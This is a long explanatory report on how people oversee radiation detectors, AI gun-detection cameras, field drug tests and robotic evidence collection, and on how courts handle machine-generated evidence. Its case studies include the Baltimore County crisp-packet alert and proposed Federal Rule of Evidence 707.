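Police officers in New Mexico follow the Department of Public Safety's *Radiological-Nuclear Detection Alarm Response* (2015). An officer wears a pager-sized detector that vibrates when it registers gamma radiation or neutrons above a set level. The table combines this procedure with the steps taught in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *International Radiological/Nuclear Training for Emergency Response* (2022), an American course on security at large public events.

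| Step | What the instrument supplies | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger | Dose rate and type of radiation | Whether to go closer, and where to stop the public |
| Locate the source | A reading that rises as the detector gets nearer | Whether the source is in a person, a bag or a vehicle |
| Measure it | Dose rates at two distances, and a spectrum | Where to hold the instrument and for how long |
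| Identify it | The closest match in its library | Whether the match is credible |
| Compare with documents and context | The substance and its strength | Whether these fit the papers and the person's account |
| Release or escalate | A saved record of the measurement | Whether the cause is harmless or specialists should take over |

To protect officers and the public, New Mexico's police first set up a boundary where the dose rate is 2 milliroentgens per hour (mR/h), roughly 200 times the natural background. Officers may stay above 100 mR/h only as long as the work requires. They need an order from the incident commander to go above 1,000 mR/h, and they may not enter areas above 10,000 mR/h.

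An officer can pass several of these limits within a few steps. A compact source that gives 2 mR/h at ten metres gives 200 mR/h at one metre and about 1,000 mR/h at 45 centimetres. Many pagers cannot measure such high rates, so the officer may need a different instrument to decide how close to go.

The officer tries to repeat the reading and separates people from their bags and vehicles to find the source. On a truck, a single hot spot suggests a compact source, while similar readings on all sides suggest a load that is slightly radioactive throughout. In New Mexico, an alarm alone does not give an officer grounds to detain or search anyone. The officer also has to consider the person's behaviour, their answers and the circumstances.

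The officer identifies the substance with a second handheld instrument, which sorts gamma rays by energy and compares the resulting spectrum with a library of known spectra. *Alarm Interdiction and Adjudication*, a US Department of Energy course, shows 20-, 60- and 300-second measurements of radioactive cobalt, in which the instrument recognised the cobalt only after 300 seconds. Holding the instrument too close to a strong source distorts the spectrum, and the screen may then show the wrong substance. An autonomous robot could probably control distance and measuring time better than a hurried officer, who could then pay more attention to the papers and the interview.

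In one of the National Nuclear Security Administration's training scenarios, a football spectator sets off an alarm at a stadium entrance. The instrument identifies technetium-99m, which hospitals use for scans, but it can't determine why he is carrying it. The man shows a medical card, specialists confirm the treatment with his doctor, and the officer lets him in.

New Mexico's officers can also close a case if they cannot verify any radiation. This makes sense after an electrical glitch, but a reading also disappears when a real source moves away. Before closing a case, officers should consider who or what has left since the alarm.

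### Reachback to remote specialists

Officers escalate a case if the substance doesn't fit the papers, if they cannot explain a neutron reading or if they doubt the identification. They can then use reachback, which means sending data from the scene to remote specialists who interpret it. The US Department of Energy's service, Triage, grew out of an incident in January 2002. Early results on a powder found in toy soldiers suggested highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. Scientists from three national laboratories reviewed the data and concluded that the powder was depleted uranium, a low threat, according to the department's *Radiological TRIAGE* (2021).

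The team at the scene sends Triage:

- the make and model of the detector, the substance it reported and any neutron count
- the distance to the source and the measuring time, which should be at least 300 seconds
- a description and photographs of the object, including any shielding
- three spectra, one of the unknown source, one of the background and one of a known source

The background spectrum shows what the instrument would register without the object. The known source shows whether the instrument's energy scale has shifted, for example because the temperature changed.

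Two nuclear scientists analyse the data separately with different software and then discuss the results by telephone. They aim to answer within 30 to 60 minutes. In a training example, responders find a wooden box and their instrument identifies caesium-137. The specialists agree, but they also estimate that the box holds a strong source behind lead, which the responders had not reported. The responders needed this estimate, as well as the correct identification, to judge how dangerous the source was.

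*DHS Regional Reachback* (Bowerman, Archer and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar service that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2006, with a target of 30 minutes. The paper cites studies from 2004 and earlier in which common handheld instruments identified fewer than half of the sources correctly. That figure is a reason to have specialists available, but manufacturers have since improved the instruments, so it is not an estimate of today's error rate.

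In February 2008, police were testing a new vehicle-mounted detector when it registered neutrons from a truck carrying cobalt-60, which does not emit them. A handheld instrument then identified the cargo as cobalt-57, which did not match the papers. Specialists found that heavy shielding had distorted the spectrum. The shielding contained 3.2 tonnes of depleted uranium, which would emit about 50,000 neutrons a second, and this explained the first detector's reading. The specialists judged the truck harmless, partly because the police knew the shipper, but never found out why the handheld instrument had indicated cobalt-57. To settle the case, they had needed to know what the casks were made of and who had sent them, as well as what the spectrum showed.

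#### When the connection fails

Responders cannot count on outside help arriving quickly. FEMA's *Radiological Dispersal Device Response Planning Guidance* (2017), on bombs that scatter radioactive material, assumes that local agencies must rely on their own equipment and training in the first hours. If the data link fails but the telephone works, an officer can read the substance, dose rate, distance and neutron count to a specialist, who can judge whether they are consistent but cannot reanalyse the spectrum.

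If the telephone fails too, New Mexico's general rule is to treat the incident as suspect until proven otherwise, so the boundary should stay in place. The log should record "sent, no reply", not an all-clear. Without reachback, operators are likely to launch too many responses and take too long to resolve alarms, according to *The Importance of Technical Reachback in the Adjudication of Radiation Alarms* (2009).

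### Why the second check has to be independent

A second check is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose the hypothetical sensor sounds an alarm at the station, where the chance of a hazard after an alarm is 4.5 per cent. The commander can repeat the reading, use an instrument that works on a different principle, or send someone to look for warning labels, dead vegetation or people with symptoms.

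The following figures are also invented. Nine in ten of the sensor's alarms without a hazard have a lasting cause, such as slightly radioactive tiles, and will recur on a repeat reading. The rest come from momentary faults and recur 2 per cent of the time. A real hazard sets off the sensor again 98 per cent of the time. The other instrument is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's. The person finds suspicious signs in half of the cases with a hazard and in 5 per cent of those without one.

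| Second check | Chance of a hazard if the check is positive | Chance of a hazard if it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat reading, same sensor | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Instrument with a different principle | 69% | 0.2% |
| Person looking for signs | 32% | 2.4% |

A second alarm from the same sensor adds almost no evidence, as with the repeated positive tests of one anthrax sample in Salt Lake City. A repeat reading is still worthwhile because it takes seconds and can expose a momentary fault. If the other instrument sounds or the person finds signs, the probability rises above the 17 per cent threshold for evacuation. If the person finds nothing, the probability remains above the 2 per cent threshold for protective suits, so responders keep them on.

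Instruments that work on different principles can still fail together. West, Wood and Forrester, in *Testing and Evaluation of Passive Radiation Detection Equipment for Homeland Security*, describe a Coast Guard trial in which a ship's radio interfered with new detectors. Two different types of instrument beside that radio might both have given false readings. One instrument can also set off another, because some handheld identifiers contain a small caesium source for calibration that a more sensitive detector nearby can pick up. The Department of Energy course therefore teaches operators to keep the two at least five metres apart. Otherwise, the team may mistake a reading from the calibration source for confirmation of caesium at the scene.

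People's observations are useful even when they are less accurate than instruments, because people make different mistakes. They may mistake drought damage for chemical damage, and some hazards produce no symptoms for hours or days. Here too, it helps if the responder forms her own view first. If her choice of protection doesn't depend on the suspected substance, the commander can ask what she sees before telling her which substance the software flagged.

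The two Triage scientists work separately, which helps them catch each other's mistakes, but they rely on the same spectrum and neither can correct it if the officer measured in the wrong place. Software that combines the checks has to allow for such shared errors to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

### What to do before the answer arrives

Measuring three spectra for five minutes each takes 15 minutes, and Triage takes another 30 to 60, so the officer may wait 45 to 75 minutes. FEMA bases its early-response guidance on a notional 100 minutes, which it admits is optimistic. Waiting for the specialists before acting could use up most of that time.

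If the alarm gives a reason to, responders should at once put on masks, move back, stop people from entering and move bystanders upwind, because these steps usually cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Evacuating a care home, closing a port or detaining someone can do serious harm if the alarm is false, so a check is often worth the delay. As in the earlier choice between approval and a veto, the commander has to weigh the expected harm of acting needlessly against the expected harm of delay.

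The longer a check takes, the more harm the delay can do. A commander might reasonably wait two minutes for a second instrument before evacuating a station, but not an hour for a laboratory result. She can also make the delay less harmful by opening exits, calling buses and warning staff during the check.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI camera system had flagged him as possibly holding a gun, but he had only a packet of crisps. Although the case didn't involve a chemical or radiation alarm, it shows how a correct review can fail to prevent a response.

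The system, made by Omnilert, searches camera images for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff check an alert before it goes to the school district's safety staff, who validate or cancel it. Only a validated alert should lead to a police response. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline.

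| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

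The reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes. The principal did not see the cancellation and, eleven minutes later, started the response it was meant to prevent. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

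A principal who sees what looks like a gun near students, and no sign that anyone has ruled it out, has good reason to call for help. The message also lost information as it was passed on, since "a suspicious person with a weapon" mentions neither the software nor the cancellation. According to BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*, the police said that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Omnilert told the BBC that the process had "functioned as intended". That may be true of the company's own part, but a review can protect people only if its result reaches those who are about to act.

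Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that someone will miss its cancellation. If each recipient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing any given cancellation and calling for an armed response, 1,000 cancelled alerts would lead to 1.5 such calls on average. A safer design would replace the original image with a prominent "cancelled" notice, so anyone who opened the old link would see it. The police dispatcher could also check the alert's status before sending officers.

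The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded school police officers of the after-hours procedure. Administrators with concerns must now speak directly to senior staff. The Inspector General recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. Retraining depends on people remembering what to do under stress, whereas the app could make a cancellation harder to miss. Investigators could not confirm that all administrators had received the original training, because the district provided no attendance logs.

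In November 2026, students sued the school district, the police department and Omnilert (CBS News, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that officials introduced the technology without protocols to protect students from false alerts (Griffith, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, 2026), and that the software had given a 90 per cent probability that there was a gun (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026).

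### Training for wrong outputs and lost connections

New Mexico's officers must train before using the detectors and attend periodic refreshers. Bowerman and colleagues report that the homeland security specialists drilled weekly. Crews also need the drills suggested earlier, in which the system is sometimes wrong.

An instructor can plant harmless sources, such as an old watch with radium paint or a camera lens containing thorium, both on the National Nuclear Security Administration's checklist of legal items. To simulate a miss, the instructor can keep the screen clear while actors show symptoms, and see whether the crew trusts the screen over the symptoms. Most outputs should still be correct. If half are wrong, as in the experiment with the West Point cadets, crews may be more suspicious than they would be at work.

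Instructors should keep planted errors off any system that is handling real incidents, and they should tell crews the right answers soon afterwards, since students in the inspection experiment used a good aid much better when they had feedback. The Kenwood case suggests another exercise, in which the instructor cancels an alert halfway through and measures how long everyone takes to stop.

Crews should do part of some exercises without the drone map or the threat estimate, using only handheld instruments, the wind direction and what they can see. This would prepare them for a failed connection and address the fear among Philadelphia's firefighters that officers might lose their skills.

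Officers in the Department of Energy course are asked to complete an alarm log for every case, recording the instrument, reading, identification and explanation. A log for autonomous systems should also record what the screen showed, what the person did and what later proved to be the cause. It should cover accepted outputs as well as overrides, because extra paperwork for overrides alone would probably discourage them.

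### Measuring whether oversight works

The number of overrides is a poor measure of how well people oversee a system. Suppose two crews each receive 100 detections in exercises, 80 correct and 20 wrong.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Detections rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong detections caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct detections rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Average delay before acting on a correct detection | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

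Both crews have the same override rate, but Crew B would have done just as well by rejecting one detection in five at random. Crew A is much better at spotting errors but takes three minutes longer to act on correct detections. That delay could be fatal if the action is putting on a mask, but quite acceptable if it is closing a port.

A service should also measure how often crews question a detector that has been deliberately silenced as a test, and how long a cancellation takes to reach everyone who might act on the alarm. At Kenwood, measuring only the review would have given an excellent score.

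According to West and colleagues, testers generally may not change a detector's settings between the test for false alarms and the test for real sources, because they could make it less sensitive for the first and more sensitive for the second. An exercise should likewise mix correct and wrong detections, because a crew that expects only errors can score perfectly by rejecting everything.

Tests of whether an instrument can identify a substance typically use about ten trials, which is too few to show that a crew reliably catches errors. If a crew catches ten planted errors out of ten, its true rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 95 per cent would take 59 catches out of 59. Few crews will train that often, so services would have to combine results from many crews, which would hide differences between them.

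Records from real incidents are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software first flagged in Baltimore County, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts sent on to the schools required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects led to a police call, but they do not measure how often a reviewer dismissed a real gun. A service could estimate the corresponding error for radiation alarms by having specialists re-examine a random sample of saved spectra from cases that officers closed as harmless, without telling the specialists what the officers had decided.

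## How investigators turn a detection into evidence

An alarm can justify protective suits and still fall far short of proof in court. At the invented casualty scene, an alarm meant a 95 per cent chance that the hazard was present, and a 2 per cent chance was enough to justify suits. A prosecutor has to prove which substance it was, that somebody released it deliberately and that the defendant was that person. If the evidence makes each of these points 95 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 86 per cent, so some part of the prosecution's account would be wrong in about one such case in seven.

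The 95 per cent also depended heavily on the commander's starting estimate of 30 per cent, which she based on the people who had collapsed. Forensic scientists often report the strength of a test result separately from such background knowledge. This sensor's alarm is 47.5 times as likely when the hazard is present as when it is absent, both at the casualty scene and at the station. A court can combine that figure with the other evidence without counting the casualties twice.

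### The commander's question and the investigator's

| | Incident commander | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What should we do now? | What happened, and who did it? |
| Time available | Seconds to hours | Days to years |
| Proof needed | In the earlier examples, 2% for suits and 17% for an evacuation | More likely than not in most civil cases, beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones |
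| Cost of believing a false alarm | Heat, slow work or a needless evacuation | An innocent person in prison |
| Cost of dismissing a real hazard | Injury or death | An offender who goes free |

Comparing the harm done by each kind of error gives a rough idea of how far apart the standards are. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Courts don't use a number, and many people would set it higher.

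A fire service that sets a low alarm threshold to protect its crews will give investigators many alarms with innocent causes. This does little harm if investigators treat each alarm as a reason to take a sample.

### Presumptive and confirmatory tests

A presumptive test is a quick field test that suggests which substance is present, and a confirmatory test in a laboratory then establishes it. *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023) describes how an American forensic working group sorts drug tests by how selective they are. Category A methods, such as mass spectrometry, identify a substance from its structure. Category B methods, such as gas chromatography, rely on chemical or physical characteristics that other substances may share. Category C methods, which include colour-change tests, are the least selective.

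Whether a test is confirmatory depends on how it is run as well as on the method. Some handheld instruments use Raman spectroscopy, a category A laser method, but officers still use them for presumptive tests. A laboratory can run a blank sample to check that its equipment is clean, measure a known sample for comparison and have a second analyst review the result. An officer at the roadside, or a robot in a loading bay, usually does none of this. Repeating a test isn't enough, since the harmless relative of the tularemia bacterium could pass both stages of BioWatch's testing.

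Some equipment falls between the two. GIFT, another EU research project, developed a battery-powered box that can identify nerve agents such as sarin at the scene within an hour or two, according to King. That is too slow for deciding whether to wear masks, but detectives could use the result to decide what to look for in a suspect's flat that evening.

### Detection dogs at fire scenes

Fire investigators have worked for decades with trained dogs, which are very sensitive detectors but cannot explain their alerts. A dog searches the debris and alerts its handler to petrol or another ignitable liquid, which may mean that someone started the fire deliberately. NFPA 921, the standard American guide to fire investigation, has included a section on dogs since 1996. *A Critical Review of Admissibility of Canine Alerts in Arson Cases* (Hewitt and Hewitt, 2021) reports that the guide recommends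 using dogs to choose samples for the laboratory and warns that a dog may not be able to tell an ignitable liquid from background materials. The guide also states that an alert without laboratory confirmation "should not be considered validated". The 2021 edition adds that nobody should offer such an alert as evidence of an ignitable liquid in a criminal or civil case.

Courts have often admitted these alerts anyway. Hewitt and Hewitt reviewed more than 100 American and Canadian decisions and found that most of those dealing with dog alerts allowed them. Defence lawyers often failed to object. When they did object, many judges accepted an unconfirmed alert if other evidence supported it. That evidence was frequently an investigator's opinion that burn marks on the floor showed where someone had poured a liquid. Such marks can have several other causes, and an investigator who knows that the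 dog has alerted may be more inclined to see a pour pattern, so the two findings may not be independent. *Unconfirmed accelerants*, a legal analysis that also covers England and Wales, found that courts there had also failed to exclude such testimony, even after negative laboratory tests.

Handlers can reasonably argue that the dog may be right when the laboratory is wrong. Dogs have responded to as little as 50 picolitres of partly evaporated petrol, while the most common laboratory methods need about 0.1 to 1 microlitre, according to *Sensitive and Representative Extraction of Petroleum-Based Ignitable Liquids From Fire Debris* (2022). That is 2,000 to 20,000 times as much. A negative laboratory result may therefore mean only that the sample contained too little petrol for the method to detect.

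Suppose a dog's alert means an 80 per cent chance that petrol is present, and the laboratory finds petrol in 60 per cent of the samples that contain it and in none of the others. After a negative result, the chance of petrol is still 62 per cent. That might satisfy a civil court, but it is far too low to convict someone of arson. The 80 per cent is also the hardest figure for a court to check, because lawyers cannot question the dog about its alert.

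The 2022 paper proposes using a more sensitive laboratory method, but only on debris that a dog has selected. Testing all debris this way would cause problems because traces of petroleum are common in homes and the environment. The same approach could work for robots. If a robot's sensor can detect smaller amounts of a substance than the laboratory can, its operators should find out before an incident and arrange a more sensitive confirmatory test. Even a confirmed trace proves only that the substance was there, since petrol in a garage, for example, may have come from a lawnmower.

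### Field drug tests and guilty pleas

Many American cases that involve a field drug test end before a laboratory has tested the substance. An officer puts a sample into a pouch of chemicals, which typically costs $2 to $10, and compares the colour with a chart. The chemicals react with compounds that many legal products also contain. Yan (2026) reports in *These common drug tests lead to tens of thousands of wrongful arrests* that bird droppings from a car have tested positive for cocaine. One manufacturer warns that the results are "merely presumptive" and tells users to have a laboratory confirm all of them.

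Miller and colleagues estimate that police use these tests in about 773,000 drug arrests a year, and that the tests implicate around 30,000 people who have no illegal drugs. That would be about 4 per cent of the arrests. The researchers emphasise that nobody knows the true error rate. A group that campaigns for people wrongly accused because of such tests paid for part of the work.

Their survey shows how a presumptive result can become final. Of the 18 prosecutors' offices that replied, 16 let people plead guilty before a laboratory had tested the substance. All 18 required a laboratory test before a trial, but about 95 per cent of American criminal cases end without a trial. Two thirds of drug laboratories reported that nobody asked them to test samples in cases with a plea agreement. Eighteen offices are too few for a national estimate, but their replies show how a mistake can go undiscovered.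 A person in jail may plead guilty to get out, and the laboratory then never tests the sample.

Delay makes this more likely. In South Carolina, sheriff's deputies ran several field tests on Bryan Getchius's bottle of prescription pills and charged him with trafficking fentanyl. He spent 15 days in jail and seven months under house arrest. The state laboratory took more than a year and a half to report that the pills were the bowel medicine named on the label, according to Reason's *Colorado Becomes First State To Protect Defendants Against Faulty Roadside Drug Tests* (2026).

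#### Why the published error rates differ so much

Yan reports error rates of about 4 per cent from manufacturers' studies, 15 to 38 per cent from the University of Pennsylvania researchers, and 79 to 91 per cent in some correctional settings that New York City's Department of Investigation examined. These figures may partly reflect differences in the base rate, which is how often the tested items contained drugs. In an audit in Savannah, Georgia, the laboratory found no controlled substance in 6 of 39 samples that had tested positive. The share of positive results that were wrong, 15.4 per cent, depends on the base rate as well as on the test, so it is not a false positive rate, although Miller and colleagues call it one.

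Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of drugs and gives a positive result for 5 per cent of harmless items. If 70 per cent of the items contain drugs, about 2 per cent of the positive results are wrong. If only 2 per cent contain drugs, 72 per cent are wrong. A police force therefore cannot apply an error rate from roadside arrests to a prison's post. The Savannah audit is also small, and nobody recorded how its cases were chosen.

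#### Laws that require or encourage confirmation

New Zealand law requires a laboratory to confirm a positive roadside saliva test before police issue the driver an infringement notice. New Zealand Police's *Roadside drug testing operating nationwide* (2026) reports that 134 of 4,143 roadside saliva tests were positive from December 2025 to June 2026. If the test wrongly flagged 1 in 100 drivers who were under the limit, about 40 of those 134 results would be wrong.

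The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1020*, which the governor signed in March 2026, requires officers who have used a colour test to issue a summons instead of making an arrest if the only charge is a lower-level possession offence. Before accepting a guilty plea to drug possession in a case with such a test, the judge must warn the defendant about false positives and the right to request a laboratory test. The law is more limited than some headlines suggest. Defendants still have to ask for the laboratory test, and the limit on arrests would not have helped someone in Getchius's position, because he was accused of trafficking.

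### What ROCSAFE's robots would collect

ROCSAFE aimed to collect samples that a laboratory could test later. The commander would use the drones' results to draw up an action plan for the response and an evidence plan for the investigation. Ground robots would then drive in along routes chosen by software to avoid hazards, and would collect, bag, tag, document and store the material, according to CORDIS. King describes a six-wheeled prototype about 1.5 metres long, meant to pick up items such as a gun, partly exploded material or a liquid sample. The project's coordinator told him the robot would do this in a way that "will stand up in court".

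A robot collecting evidence can record the exact position of every item, film each movement and follow the same procedure at any hour, but it can also spread contamination. A gripper that picks up a leaking bottle and then a glove may leave traces of the chemical on the glove, which would wrongly connect the glove's owner to the release. The robot should therefore change or clean its tools between items, and its operators should keep a swab taken from the clean gripper before it is used, so the laboratory can check what was already on it.

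#### What the software leaves behind

Software that looks for hazards leads investigators to hazardous places, but evidence of who was responsible may be somewhere harmless, such as a phone in a hedge or a tyre mark by the gate. The survey pictures may also lack the detail to show it. With drone positions about 43 metres apart and an overlap of 20 per cent, each picture covers a width of roughly 54 metres. If the camera has 4,000 pixels across that width, each pixel covers 1.3 centimetres of ground, and a cigarette end would be about two pixels long.

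The choice of samples can also make the threat estimate seem better supported than it is. If the model's output suggests a radioactive source and the robot takes all its samples near the radiation peak, the laboratory will probably find radioactive material, but the samples could miss a chemical leak at the other end of the train. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask why every sample came from a place that fitted the police's theory.

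An evidence plan could reserve some sample containers for places the software did not flag. If contamination covered a tenth of that unflagged ground, four random samples would have a 34 per cent chance of finding it, and ten would have a 65 per cent chance. A forensic investigator who chooses places from the pictures may do better than random sampling, especially if she chooses before seeing the software's suggestions.

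### When rescue destroys traces

Rescuers unavoidably damage evidence. They move casualties, open doors, cut off clothing and wash people down, and the water can carry away the substance that investigators need to identify. Saving lives still comes first, so while anyone is in danger, the incident commander should decide what to move or wash, after the police have pointed out any small changes that could preserve important evidence.

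In the United States, a 2003 presidential directive gives the Attorney General, generally acting through the FBI, the lead in investigating terrorist acts, but it doesn't put investigators in charge of a rescue. Agencies with different responsibilities can set priorities together under an arrangement called unified command. Control of the scene can pass to the investigators once the rescue is over. The log should include the handover time, because it shows who was responsible for each later decision.

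Many of the conflicts are less severe than they sound. Responders have to remove contaminated clothing anyway, and they can put each person's clothes in a labelled bag instead of a heap. But short delays add up in a queue. If 40 people are waiting for one shower and an officer takes ten seconds to photograph each, the last person waits more than six minutes longer. A fixed camera could take the same pictures without holding anyone up.

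Decontaminating the place itself is easier to delay, because lives don't usually depend on doing it immediately. A robot could photograph and sample a contaminated room before anyone cleans it. But if the substance is spreading towards a river or a ventilation shaft, the commander may have to accept losing the traces.

### How an early label can steer later examiners

Suppose the robot tags a bottle "probable sarin" and the bottle reaches the laboratory with that label. A chemist who reads the label may look harder for sarin than for other substances, or read an unclear result as sarin. This is contextual bias, in which information about a case changes how an expert interprets the evidence. It resembles automation bias, but it can come from a detective's remark as easily as from a machine, and it can affect people who never saw the machine's screen.

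The best-known experiments used fingerprints and DNA, not evidence from hazardous scenes. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier. They falsely told the examiners that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match. Five people is a very small sample, and examiners sometimes change their minds without being misled.

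In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian published a study of DNA evidence from a rape case. Two analysts had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixed sample, and they knew that another suspect had accused him. The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts without that background. Twelve excluded him, four found the data inconclusive and only one agreed with the original conclusion. Differences between laboratories' rules could explain some of this disagreement but are unlikely to explain all of it.

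A 2012 experiment by Dror and colleagues is closer to the case of a robot's label, because the information came from a computer. A fingerprint database returns a ranked list of possible matches. The researchers put 3,680 such lists into the normal work of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. Examiners were more likely to miss the match in some positions than in others, and they made more false matches near the top of the list. Some examiners chose a wrong print near the top even when the right one was further down.

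Contextual bias can also lead a court to count the same evidence twice, as the threat model in the earlier example did with a radiation reading that it received by two routes. If the laboratory's result is unclear and the chemist relies on the robot's label to identify the sample as sarin, the court may wrongly think her report independently supports the label.

#### Revealing information in stages

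Miller and colleagues note that the best scientific practice is for laboratories not to know what else the police have learned about a case. A laboratory that handles nerve agents cannot work completely blind, though. Its staff need to know that a bottle may be lethal, and they may need some idea of the contents to choose the right test. Dror and other researchers recommend a compromise called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive information in a set order and record their opinion before each new piece. For a sample from a robot, it could work like this:

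- A case manager reads the full file and gives the chemist only the safety precautions and the broad type of hazard.
- The chemist analyses the sample and records a conclusion and how certain she is.
- The case manager reveals the robot's identification and the sensor data.
- The chemist may change her conclusion, but she keeps the original and writes down what changed her mind.

The last step lets the examiner use context to correct a mistake, for example if the robot's data show that the bottle also held a solvent that distorts the spectrum. A court can then see which part of the opinion came from the sample and which from the robot. The evidence that context can bias examiners is much stronger than the evidence that this procedure makes them more accurate, but the procedure requires little beyond the case manager's time. It matters most for unclear results, since a clean mass spectrum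 leaves less room for interpretation.

### What others need in order to test the finding

A defence expert cannot question a detection if the only record is a line reading "toxic gas, 14:32". The vapour sensor in the goods depot sounded an alarm because it read 6 ppm, just above its threshold of 5. If the manufacturer later corrected the software and the new version gave readings 20 per cent lower, the same signal would read 4.8 ppm and set off no alarm. Nobody could discover this without the raw signal, the software version and the threshold.

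| What to record | What it allows others to check |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with time, place and calibration | Whether another expert or program reaches the same conclusion |
| Versions of the software, the model and the substance library | Whether an update would change the result |
| Alarm thresholds and starting probabilities | Whether the result depended on a setting that someone chose |
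| Each output as it appeared on the screen | What the commander knew when she made a decision |
| Human overrides and acceptances, with reasons | Where a person changed the result or the robot's route |
| Places the robot skipped or could not reach | Whether a blank area means "clean" or "not checked" |
| Everyone who handled the sample, and when | Whether someone could have swapped or contaminated it |

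The last row is the chain of custody, which police have long kept for physical evidence. Digital files need one too, including a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. When a ranking or threat estimate updates every few seconds, investigators need a copy saved at each decision, because the final version may look much more certain than the one the commander saw.

If investigators use a language model to interpret the readings, they should keep their prompts. In an American environmental case, a magistrate judge ordered an expert witness to disclose her prompts as part of her methodology, though the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). In a separate case over an explosion in Houston, an expert for 3M had asked ChatGPT to show how 3M was "0% at fault". Asking a model to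 "show that this spectrum is sarin" would be just as damaging, because either prompt reveals that the expert had chosen the conclusion before the analysis.

### Proposed Rule 707 and rules elsewhere

American federal courts test expert opinions under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The opinion must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule covers a chemist who uses AI to reach her opinion, but it doesn't clearly cover an operator who presents a machine's output without knowing how the machine works. The proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the same tests to the output.

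The rule isn't in force and may never be. The committee responsible published a draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Some commentators saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. The American Association for Justice feared the draft would catch routine evidence such as location data, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action for now and set out a revised draft for further study.

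The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, although in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether developers validated the system in conditions similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. Investigators would have trouble showing similar conditions for a system tested mainly on a virtual derailment.

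At a meeting on 15 October 2026, invited experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The distinction is difficult for hazard detectors, for example, because the draft rule's definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for objectives set by people. That plainly covers a threat model like ROCSAFE's, and it might cover a handheld instrument that matches spectra to a library. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the whole AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect before 2029.

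The delay matters less for a poison detection than for a face-recognition match. A prosecutor in a poisoning case would normally call the chemist who confirmed the substance, and Rule 702 already applies to her testimony. Rule 707 would matter more if the substance had evaporated before anyone took a sample, leaving the robot's reading as the only record of it.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This puts the burden of producing that evidence on the defendant, who usually has the least access to the machine. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption, after faulty Post Office software had helped to convict innocent branch managers. Canada's judicial council has published guidance for judges on digital media, but it mainly concerns deepfakes, according to Blakes' *When The Evidence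 Is The Suspect* (2026).

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence as high-risk, though it doesn't govern what a court may admit. It will require such systems to record events automatically, and providers and users must keep those logs for at least six months unless other laws require something different. Getchius waited three times that long for a laboratory result, so a fire or police service should have its supplier keep the logs until any trial and appeal are over.
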